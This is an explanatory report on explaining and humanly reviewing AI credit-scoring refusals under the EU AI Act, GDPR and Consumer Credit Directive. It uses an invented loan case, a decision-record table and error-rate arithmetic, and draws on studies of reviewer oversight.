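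The applicant needs reasons they can understand and contest. Dirutigliano and Baldini argue that access to data does little to help people who lack the means to interpret and act on it. The applicant should be able to point to a sentence in the bank's letter and say that it is wrong.

Even official definitions of explainability depend on the reader. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, compares several. US agencies define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as enabling the people affected to understand how the system reached the outcome. A bank could meet the US definition with a formula and still not meet the OECD's, if applicants couldn't understand the formula.

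### What authorities can obtain

The financial supervisor, which normally enforces the Act against banks, has most of its express access rights against the software company. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke compiled, it can obtain:

- all information and documentation needed to demonstrate that the model meets the Act's requirements, on a reasoned request and in a language the supervisor easily understands (Article 21)
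- the automatic logs, if the software company controls them (Article 21)
- full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its tasks require, including remote access where appropriate (Article 74(12))
- the source code, but only as a last resort (Article 74(13)).

If the bank runs the software on its own servers, the software company probably does not control the logs, so the supervisor has to ask the bank. Article 26(12) obliges deployers such as the bank to cooperate, and Article 74(1) extends the general powers in EU market surveillance law to cover deployers. Articles 21 and 26(12) start to apply to credit scoring in December 2027, with the other high-risk duties.

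The software company must keep the technical documentation available for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the minimum retention period for logs is six months. Three years after the refusal, the supervisor might obtain a complete description of the model but nothing about the applicant's score. The bank should therefore keep the decision record for as long as the applicant could still bring a claim, within the limits of data protection law.

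Even if the paperwork is good, a supervisor with sufficient reason to think that the model endangers fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the supervisor finds a breach, it must require correction within 15 working days at most. Under Article 82, it can also demand measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

Financial supervisors may not be best placed to assess evidence of unfair refusals. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list discrimination among their concerns, along with bank capital and financial stability, but they find that few national authorities have issued specific guidance on managing model risk, and that this guidance tends to focus on models used for regulatory purposes. A supervisor used to looking for bad loans could overlook unfair refusals, because refused applicants have no loan to default on.

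Article 77 partly compensates for this by letting public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request information or documentation "created or maintained" under the Act if they need it for their mandate. Since the 2026 amendment, these requests go to the market surveillance authority, here the financial supervisor. The supervisor must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, get the material from the software company or the bank. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were infringed, the equality body can ask the supervisor to organise a technical test of the model and must be closely involved in it.

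The adopted article keeps the condition that a request be necessary but does not specify who assesses this, so a market surveillance authority could hold up an equality body by asking for more justification. The EDPB, which represents the national data protection authorities, had supported a central contact point in its opinion on the draft amendment but wanted the role of market surveillance authorities clarified. According to a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, *opinion on the proposed digital omnibus on ai regulation*, the EDPB wanted them to pass requests on without judging their necessity or proportionality.

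In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission pressed for changes so that equality bodies could "promptly and effectively obtain, understand and use" the documentation. A small body with no data scientists may find the documentation harder to understand than to obtain or use.

Under the AI Act, rights bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to demand information directly from companies. They might need that power to get the employee's note on the loan. No article of the Act expressly requires the note, so the bank might argue that Article 77 does not cover it.

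### The record for the loan refusal

The entries below continue the invented case. "Regulator" includes the financial supervisor and, where relevant, data protection authorities and equality bodies. CCD stands for Consumer Credit Directive.

| Field | Entry for this refusal | Readers | Legal duty it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System version | Credit model 3.2, with the matching instructions for use | Regulator | Traceability and documentation (AI Act, Articles 12, 18 and 21) |
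| Inputs and their sources | Income: high, from three payslips. Permanent contract: no, from the application form and the current contract | All three | Relevant input data (AI Act, Article 26(4)); access and correction (GDPR, Articles 15 and 16) |
| Output and threshold | Score 0.50. Threshold 0.60, set by the bank | All three | Explaining the system's role (AI Act, Article 86; CCD, Article 18(8)) |
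| Explanation, method and settings | SHAP: income +0.125, contract −0.125. Comparison group: half with a high income, half with a permanent contract. Counterfactual: 0.80 with a permanent contract | Employee: values and counterfactual. Regulator: everything. Applicant: counterfactual | Interpreting the output (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14); explaining the assessment (CCD, Article 18(8)) |
| Stability | The counterfactual holds only if income stays high. With a low income it would be 0.40. The model is less reliable for people without permanent contracts | All three, with a short version for the applicant | Understanding limitations (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) |
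| What the reviewer saw | Score, threshold, SHAP values and reliability warning. Opened the payslips and the contract. File open for 14 minutes | Regulator | Human oversight (AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2)); evidence of human involvement (GDPR, Article 22) |
| Action | Refusal confirmed by an employee with the power to approve | All three | Ability to override (AI Act, Article 14(4)(d)) |
| Reasons | The contract ends in four months. The application mentions no work after that. Proof of a renewal would reopen the question | All three | Main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86); review on request (CCD, Article 18(8)) |
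| Letter sent | Exact copy, with the date | Applicant, and any regulator handling a complaint | Notice of the rejection (CCD, Article 18(9)); explanation (AI Act, Article 86) |

The version number lets someone repeat the calculation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a warning from FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, that nobody can critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. If the bank has since moved to version 3.3 and the same application now scores 0.55, the difference is not evidence that the original score was wrong.

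Recording the source of each input helps to separate a wrong fact from a bad inference. For example, "Permanent contract: no" may come from the contract itself, or the model may have filled in an empty field. If the model filled it in, the bank can correct the entry and run the model again. If the entry is right, any objection has to concern the weight that the model or the employee gave it.

The record needs to include the explanation's settings for a similar reason. If it doesn't identify the comparison group, someone who recalculates the SHAP values with a different group might suspect that the bank altered the figures. The stability field could hold the results of an Explanation Card, if the software company supplies one.

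The field on what the reviewer saw should preserve the screen as it appeared at the time, because the software company may later redesign it. This field can show that the reviewer opened the contract, but not that they read it. The reviewer's written reasons are better evidence of reading. A reviewer is unlikely to have noted that the contract ends in four months without reading it, unless a machine suggested the sentence.

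The employee should enter the reasons before anyone drafts the letter. Later changes should appear as dated additions, with the original text still visible. Adding a fixed category, such as "income uncertain", to the free text also helps, because a regulator cannot easily count reasons that every employee words differently.

### Nannini's map of the conflicts

*Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) offers a framework for why different parties want or resist transparency. For each group, it lists the goal, the expected benefits, the costs, and the harm that could follow from reaching or missing the goal. Providers and deployers tend to prefer opacity, which protects trade secrets, saves work and lowers the risk of liability, but can damage their reputation. Oversight bodies want to protect rights without discouraging investment, and have to pay for experts. Affected people want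 to understand and contest decisions, but may receive too much information to find the part that matters.

The framework then distinguishes three settings. Explanations a company uses internally to debug a system can be very detailed, and accuracy may not be the first priority because they serve no legal purpose. Explanations for authorities must be detailed and accurate, but confidentiality rules limit the commercial risk. Explanations for affected people carry the most risk for the company because they can expose secrets, reveal bias and become evidence in court.

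This explains much of how a bank is likely to behave, although Nannini derived it from the literature and the Act's text and accepts that it needs empirical refinement. It has two gaps that matter for the loan. It groups providers with deployers, although the bank may need facts that the software company would rather not share. It also omits the bank employee who reviews the decision. That employee works inside the company, but an inaccurate explanation on their screen can lead them to refuse an applicant a loan, so the lower standard for internal debugging is wrong for them.

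### Detail against readability

Nannini's framework is inconsistent about how much detail affected people need. Its diagram suggests that they need less than authorities do, to avoid overwhelming them, while the text suggests that they may need more. Both can be right if they refer to different kinds of detail. The applicant needs more detail about their own file, such as which contract the employee looked at, and less about how the software company tested the model.

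Financial regulators have reached a similar position. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors advises that auditors and supervisors should get more comprehensive technical information than policyholders, in guidance reproduced by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. Legal scholars have proposed the same idea for the GDPR. Nannini describes Kaminski's "qualified transparency", in which individuals receive meaningful information and regulators get deeper access.

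The risk is that a bank will put every awkward fact in the regulator's layer and leave it out of the applicant's letter. A fair test of an omission is whether it changes what the applicant could challenge. The letter can leave out the comparison group for the SHAP values if it gives no SHAP values. But it has to include the warning that the model is less reliable for people without permanent contracts, because that gives the applicant a reason to ask for a review.

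More detail doesn't always mean more technical detail, even for regulators. Panigutti and colleagues, cited by Nannini, found that documentation, instructions and organisational measures could meet the Act's transparency requirements for exam-supervision software without any special explanation method. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would accept complex models with limited explainability if they perform better and the bank adds safeguards. The fields on inputs, human action and reasons then become more important, because the explanation field is less dependable.

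### Disclosure against gaming and privacy

Nannini lists gaming by users among the possible harms of disclosure. An applicant who learns that a permanent contract would raise their score might falsely claim to have one. The bank can address this by checking the contract, and an applicant who actually obtains a permanent contract has not gamed the system.

Gaming is a more serious problem when a model relies on facts that people can change without becoming more likely to repay. Dirutigliano and Baldini mention one such input, an applicant's clicks on a website. Publishing the effect of clicks would soon make them useless as an input, but that is at least as much a reason not to use them to judge creditworthiness as it is to keep their effect secret.

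The case for secrecy is stronger in some public work. Dirutigliano and Baldini would limit explanations where they could harm sensitive public interests, such as those in tax audits and counter-terrorism. If a tax office published exactly what triggers an audit, people could arrange their returns to avoid one. A private lender's refusal of a loan does not involve that kind of public interest.

Nannini suggests partial disclosure as a compromise, such as explaining how particular variables relate to each other in credit approval. A bank could disclose that a permanent contract raises the score more for high earners than for low earners, without publishing the formula. A consumer organisation would then know enough to ask why the contract's effect depends on income.

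Privacy limits what the bank can put in the record and who can see it. Comparisons with similar borrowers could identify those borrowers if the group is small. Logging every document the employee opens also raises privacy concerns for the employee, because it shows how they spend their working day. The applicant needs to know that an employee with the power to approve the loan reviewed it, but usually not the employee's name. Article 78 lets authorities request only strictly necessary data and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it.

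### Defending the decision against finding the mistake

An employee who expects lawyers to read their note will probably write something like "All documents reviewed, decision in line with policy." That sentence protects the bank but contains nothing anyone could check. A note written to help people find mistakes would record what the employee was unsure about, for instance that the applicant has had temporary contracts for six years without a gap and that nobody has asked whether the contract will be renewed.

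Nannini's account of liability helps explain why banks end up with defensive records. A company that discloses little gives an opponent less to use in court, and an inaccurate explanation can increase the company's liability. A bank's lawyers might therefore reasonably advise staff to keep doubts out of the file.

But the advice can hurt the bank, because identical notes on hundreds of refusals look like rubber-stamping, and the bank may need to prove that its employees made real decisions. A note that records a specific doubt and what the employee did about it is much better proof. If the employee did nothing about the doubt, the note will embarrass the bank, but the real problem is that the bank refused a loan over a point it could have checked with a phone call.

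The record would be more useful if its reasons field included the compulsory question "What would change this decision?" In the loan case, the answer is proof of a renewal. The employee can look for it before confirming the refusal, the bank can ask for it in the letter, and a regulator can later check whether the bank reconsidered when applicants supplied such proof.

### What can share a source

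The software should fill in the employee's screen, the regulator's extract and the applicant's letter from a single record of the model version, inputs, score, threshold, action and reasons, because each retyping could introduce discrepancies. Explanations can take different forms, such as SHAP values for the employee and a counterfactual for the applicant, as long as the software calculates them from the same model version and inputs.

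Other material has to be written separately. No explanation method will produce a prompt for the employee to ask about a renewal, so someone has to write one from the instructions for use and past mistakes. The letter also needs its own wording, which a person should check against the record.

Tests for discrimination also need data that the record should not contain. The Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from using sensitive data such as religion in the assessment, so no one can tell from the files whether the model treats religious groups differently. The 2026 amendment lets deployers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The bank should keep this data separate from the files that employees use to decide on loans.

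### When versions contradict each other

Some explanations seem to contradict each other but can both be correct. For example, the technical documentation may rank income as the most important input overall, while the employee's screen gives contract status the same weight as income for this applicant. The bank can use the recorded settings to explain the difference.

Other contradictions between accounts of a decision are real. A bank's letter might tell the applicant that an employee examined their payslips when the record shows that nobody opened them. Or the bank might tell the data protection authority that the employee made the decision, so the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply, and then tell an equality body that the refusal followed from an objective score that left no room for prejudice. It is hard to see how both accounts could be true of the same refusal.

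Someone is likely to notice if the bank's explanations to regulators, reviewers and applicants don't match. The employee's notes about the applicant are probably personal data, so the applicant may be able to obtain a copy. Article 77 of the AI Act requires market surveillance authorities and rights bodies to cooperate and exchange information, and Article 99(5) allows fines for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the credit agency also had to explain the mismatch between the disclosed score and the refusal.

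An honest mistake is easier to correct. If the bank discovers after sending the letter that the payslips were never opened, it should have an employee review them, add a dated entry to the record and send the applicant a new, accurate explanation. Changing the old entry to match the letter would falsify the record.

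## How is a review process built around explanations?

An honest record of a review is of little use if the review was poor. The AI Act requires human oversight but doesn't set out how the bank employee should review a refusal, so the bank has to decide which files to examine, what to show the employee and in what order, and how to tell whether the review improves decisions.

Several authorities have published practical advice, none of which binds the bank. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains why human review often fails, and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns the advice into a self-assessment. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens),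 covers similar topics, and the authority finalised it in July 2025. In the UK, the data protection regulator (ICO) and The Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, wrote *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022). That guidance is not a statutory code, and the ICO put it under review after UK law changed in June 2025.

### Review can add more errors than it removes

Suppose the system refuses 300 loans in a month, and 30 of those refusals are wrong. Employees review all 300. They overturn 40% of the wrong refusals, which corrects 12 errors. They also overturn 5% of the 270 correct refusals, which creates 13.5 new errors on average. The review therefore increases the bank's wrong decisions from 30 to an average of 31.5.

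These employees are much better than chance, since they are eight times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one. But there are nine times as many right refusals. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

(share of wrong refusals overturned) / (share of right refusals overturned) > (number of right refusals) / (number of wrong refusals)

Human review is less likely to improve decisions when the system is more accurate. If only 15 of the 300 refusals were wrong, employees would have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one for the review to fix more errors than it introduced.

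Counting all errors equally may be unfair to the employees, though. A wrong refusal can make someone lose a home, while a wrong approval costs the bank money and may leave the borrower with a debt they can't repay. If the bank treats a wrong refusal as twice as serious as a wrong approval, the review reduces the total harm from 60 to 49.5 and is worthwhile. The bank should choose the weighting before it judges its reviewers.

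The table compares ways of running the review. "Better explanations" assumes that employees overturn 60% of wrong refusals and 3% of right ones. "Better case selection" assumes that the bank sends only 100 files to review and that these include 24 of the 30 wrong refusals.

| Review | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong decisions left | Share of the 300 refusals overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
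| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| Original review | 12 | 13.5 | 31.5 | 8.5% |
| Employees overturn files at random | 2.6 | 23.0 | 50.4 | 8.5% |
| Better explanations | 18 | 8.1 | 20.1 | 8.7% |
| Better case selection | 9.6 | 3.8 | 24.2 | 4.5% |
| Both improvements | 14.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 5.6% |

The last column is the override rate, which many organisations track because it is easy to count. Here it is 8.5% both for employees who think and for employees who pick files at random. Better explanations remove 11 errors but barely change the override rate.

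Real override rates are just as ambiguous. According to the EDPS, an audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could mean that the tool was good or that officers had stopped questioning it.

### The steps in order

A bank that wants both improvements could organise the work like this:

| Step | What the person doing it sees | Failure it guards against | Main cost |
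| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose cases | Flags for uncertainty, known weak spots and missing data | Too little time for the files that need it | Wrong refusals outside the selection go out unexamined |
| Form a first view | The application and documents, without the score | Anchoring on the score | More time per file, and some good advice ignored |
| Weigh the evidence | Facts for and against repayment | A one-sided case for refusal | Mental effort, and a display that someone has to build and test |
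| Check the file | The model's inputs beside the documents, then the score and SHAP values | Wrong or missing data | Several minutes per file |
| Decide and write reasons | The threshold and the counterfactual | Rubber-stamping | Writing time, and more staff if two people decide |
| Answer the applicant | The counterfactual and the written reasons, which go into the letter | Errors that only the applicant can spot | Staff to handle replies |
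| Sample closed cases | The full record, with the first decision hidden at the start | Bad habits that nobody notices | A second reviewer's time |
| Report to the provider | Confirmed errors, grouped by cause, with the explanations shown at the time | The same error in thousands of later files | A proper investigation of each error |

### Choosing which refusals get a full review

Lenders already select cases for review. HIIG found that credit checks in consumer lending often use a traffic-light system. Green means approval, red means refusal, and staff forward yellow cases to risk analysts. Reviewing yellow cases is a sensible use of analysts' time, because small facts can change the result.

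But a score far from the threshold can still be wrong. If someone typed a high income as a low one, a high earner without a permanent contract would score 0.30 in the loan model, well into the red range. The bank should therefore also select files with missing or contradictory data, files from groups for which the model is known to be weak, and a few files at random. HIIG found that front-desk staff also help applicants avoid input errors when they apply.

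Flagging a case does not guarantee a better decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) works through loan scenarios in which the lender sees a yellow flag when the model's prediction is uncertain. The lender may accept an uncertain refusal anyway, or may take the flag as a reason to refuse an applicant when the prediction favours approval. The paper calls this second outcome the central risk of the design. A bank that flags approvals as well as refusals should check which applicants are refused loans as a result.

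Selecting only refusals for review also reveals the model's recommendation before the employee opens a file. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. For the bank, these would be applications that the model recommends approving. Reviewing them takes extra time, but it keeps the employee from assuming that every application should be refused.

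There is a legal cost too, because a refusal that no one examines falls under the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions.

### A first view without the score

The employee opens the file, reads the documents and records a provisional decision before seeing the software's score. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, this is because people tend to fix on whatever they see first, so a label such as "potential fraudster" influences how they interpret everything they read afterwards. The EDPS gives the example of radiology, where some clinics encourage doctors to judge an image before they see the system's assessment.

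If the bank stores both the provisional and the final decision, it can see how often the score changed an employee's mind, and whether the change was for the better.

The drawback of judging first is that reviewers may then ignore good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate. For small loans, a short enforced wait before the score appears may be enough. The bank can reserve the full procedure for large loans and for applicants for whom the model is known to be inaccurate.

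Some evidence from real lending supports having reviewers start out sceptical of the AI's recommendations. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when Lu encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

### Evidence for and against

Most explanation software makes a recommendation and then gives reasons for it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares this to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described the two in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

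Miller proposes building software on Prudence's model and calls this approach "evaluative AI". The software may rule out unlikely options but doesn't have to recommend one. The person picks an option to examine and sees the evidence for and against it, regardless of how likely the system rates it. In Miller's sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the software narrows seven conditions to three. A doctor who selects one of them learns that the lesion's colour and location support it and that its asymmetric shape counts against it.

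The proposal draws on research showing that experts often start with a hunch and then test it. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, the best decisions came from trainees who quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who clung to their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

Le and colleagues turned the proposal into software with a measure called weight of evidence:

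weight of evidence = log [ P(fact, given this outcome) / P(fact, given any other outcome) ]

Suppose that 50% of borrowers who repaid had a high income, compared with 25% of those who didn't repay. A high income then has a weight of log(0.50/0.25) = +0.69 in favour of repayment. If 30% of those who repaid and 60% of the others had no permanent contract, not having one has a weight of log(0.30/0.60) = −0.69. The employee would see two facts with equal and opposite weights, which is a better prompt for further questions than "refuse". Adding the weights assumes that income and contract status are independent within each group of borrowers, which may not be true.

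#### Tests of evaluative AI

Le and colleagues asked 302 non-experts to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the 12 houses.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The recommendation and the evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
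| Evidence on all three prices, with no recommendation | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw evidence on all three prices also made better-calibrated judgements and took no longer to decide. But for one house, the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price, and many participants followed it.

The results are less encouraging for a bank, because its model is wrong much less often. If employees changed their behaviour by the same amounts on the 300 refusals, the evidence display would correct about six more wrong refusals but overturn about 18 more right ones. Bank staff may well behave differently from people guessing house prices, but the bank should still test the display at its own error rate before adopting it.

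Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no gain in accuracy. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Recommendations made people accept a theme on weaker evidence, particularly when an explanation came with them. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation required about as much evidence as people with no AI. They also took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task did not prevent people from accepting weaker evidence, though the participants were not professionals.

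Benk and Miller consider a stable standard of evidence valuable even when accuracy stays the same, because it affects which errors people make. That matters in lending, where wrongly approving a loan and wrongly refusing one harm different people. But the standard still shifted when people received a recommendation along with tools for exploring the evidence, so the bank can't just put an extra panel next to the score. Showing the evidence first and the score later is a plausible compromise, although neither experiment tested that order.

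Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore, rather than for every decision. Miller also accepts that it will probably take more effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. A bank with 300 refusals a month could use it for selected files, but probably not for all of them.

### Checking the explanation against the file

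The employee now compares the data the model used with the documents. The screen should first show "Permanent contract: no" beside the contract itself, and only then the score and the SHAP values. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives examples of what a person can catch here: a misplaced comma that can make an amount look fraudulent, or an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected.

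Suppose the employee corrects a wrong contract entry and the score rises to 0.80. The approval then agrees with the model, so the bank should count it as a data correction, not an override. If the bank counted the two together, it couldn't tell whether it had a problem with its data or with its model.

Staff may also have reasons to avoid explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants played loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. The bank should therefore include the explanation in every review and should not pay reviewers based on repayment alone.

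### Deciding, and when to use two people

The employee then decides and records the reasons, which takes time. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload per shift.

For decisions with serious effects, the EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to review each case independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements. That procedure matters more than it may seem. If two employees independently review all 300 refusals, each with the original rates of 40% and 5%, the results are:

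- If both must agree to overturn a refusal, they correct 4.8 errors and create 0.7, which leaves 25.9 wrong decisions.
- If either can overturn it alone, they correct 19.2 and create 26.3, which leaves 37.1.
- If a third employee decides whenever they disagree, the team corrects 10.6 and creates 2.0, which leaves 21.4.

The third arrangement gives the best result by this count but takes about 640 reviews instead of 300. That result also depends on employees making unrelated mistakes. Colleagues with the same training and screen will often miss the same things, so the real gain would be smaller.

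### Answering the applicant

The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute separate the task of turning a system's results into understandable reasons from that of preparing the staff who use the system. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on such explanations on 21 April 2026 (Bodewits, Flamant and Baltus, 2026, *What Dutch AI Decision-Making Guidance Means For Cos*). The guidelines distinguish general explanations of the process from specific ones, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*.

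The applicant is also the last person who can catch an error that nobody at the bank could see, such as a failure to account for a contract renewed last week. It is often easier to ask before refusing. But a phone call can also burden the applicant, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises training reviewers to recognise when a request for more information would do so.

### Closed cases and feedback to the provider

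The EDPS gives 10% as an example of the share of decision logs to sample, and wants both positive and negative outcomes included. In the original review, employees confirmed about 275 refusals, of which 18 were wrong. A random 10% sample would contain about 27 of these files and only about two of the 18 errors. That is enough to keep staff attentive but not to reveal a pattern, so the bank should sample more heavily where it expects trouble. The EDPS paper adds that sampling happens after the decision, so the applicant may have lost the house by the time someone finds the mistake, and that people outside the sample benefit only if the bank acts on what it learns.

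The bank should send errors caused by the model or its instructions back to the software company, but only after confirming them. In the original review, 13.5 of the 25.5 overrides were mistakes. If the company retrained the model using every override as the right answer, more than half of those corrections would make it worse.

The bank should also use feedback to consider whether to use the system at all. In the EDPS's view, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is not ready for use. When the company changes the model, the bank has to revise its training and selection rules, because employees may be watching for faults that no longer exist.

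### Measuring whether review works

An organisation may have to prove that its reviewers make a difference. The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) reported that the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) had raised a concern that human intervention after the automated selection of cases was not always meaningful, or that the administration could not yet show that it was. The authority asked for a plan by 1 December 2025.

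The Dutch guidance treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation. Four other measures tell the bank more.

**Planted test cases.** The bank slips invented applications with known errors into the queue. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted the threat. The bank must plant correct refusals too, or it will reward employees who overturn everything. It also needs many cases. If employees catch 12 of 30 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. The test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

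With both rates, the bank can calculate sensitivity, the measure that Benk and Miller used to separate people's ability to tell cases apart from their general willingness to say yes:

d′ = Z(share of wrong refusals overturned) − Z(share of right refusals overturned)

Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The original reviewers score 1.39, and they score 2.13 with better explanations. Employees who overturn files at random score 0. The override rate is almost the same in all three cases.

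In a second review, another employee decides a closed case without seeing the first decision. Frequent disagreement shows that the outcome depends on which employee decides the case. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both employees may make the same mistake.

**Time per case.** The Dutch authority sets no ideal review time because the right length depends on the decision. Sudden drops in review time, or much shorter times late in a shift, are more informative than the average.

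The bank should track how many complaints succeed and why. The number of complaints alone is misleading, because a clear letter may prompt more complaints and a vague one may discourage people with a good case.

Measuring reviewers' work can make them less willing to question the algorithm. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that this may happen when employees feel watched, and it has happened in practice.

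### Polish job centres and a small-business lender

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories based on facts such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the algorithm's choice, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

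The Dutch advisers' handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned staff that the ministry would check changes and that they would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely went against the algorithm. Agreeing with it needed no justification, so it was the safe choice. The bank can avoid this incentive to agree by requiring the same written reasons for a confirmed refusal as for an override, and by checking both equally often.

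A lender to small businesses had a better experience, described in the slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*. Its staff made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI then decided alone until mid-2023. After that, the company brought back loan officers to decide on the AI's recommendations, with the power to override its refusals. One reason was to reach clients for whom "soft" information, which is hard to capture as data, might matter more.

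Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that officers added more to loan profits, beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved, when decisions used more soft information. They added less where their own interests could conflict with the company's. This fits the Colorado child protection trial, in which the social workers also had information that the model lacked. But Chen and colleagues measured profits only on approved loans, so their results don't show how many good applicants the officers and the AI still turned away.
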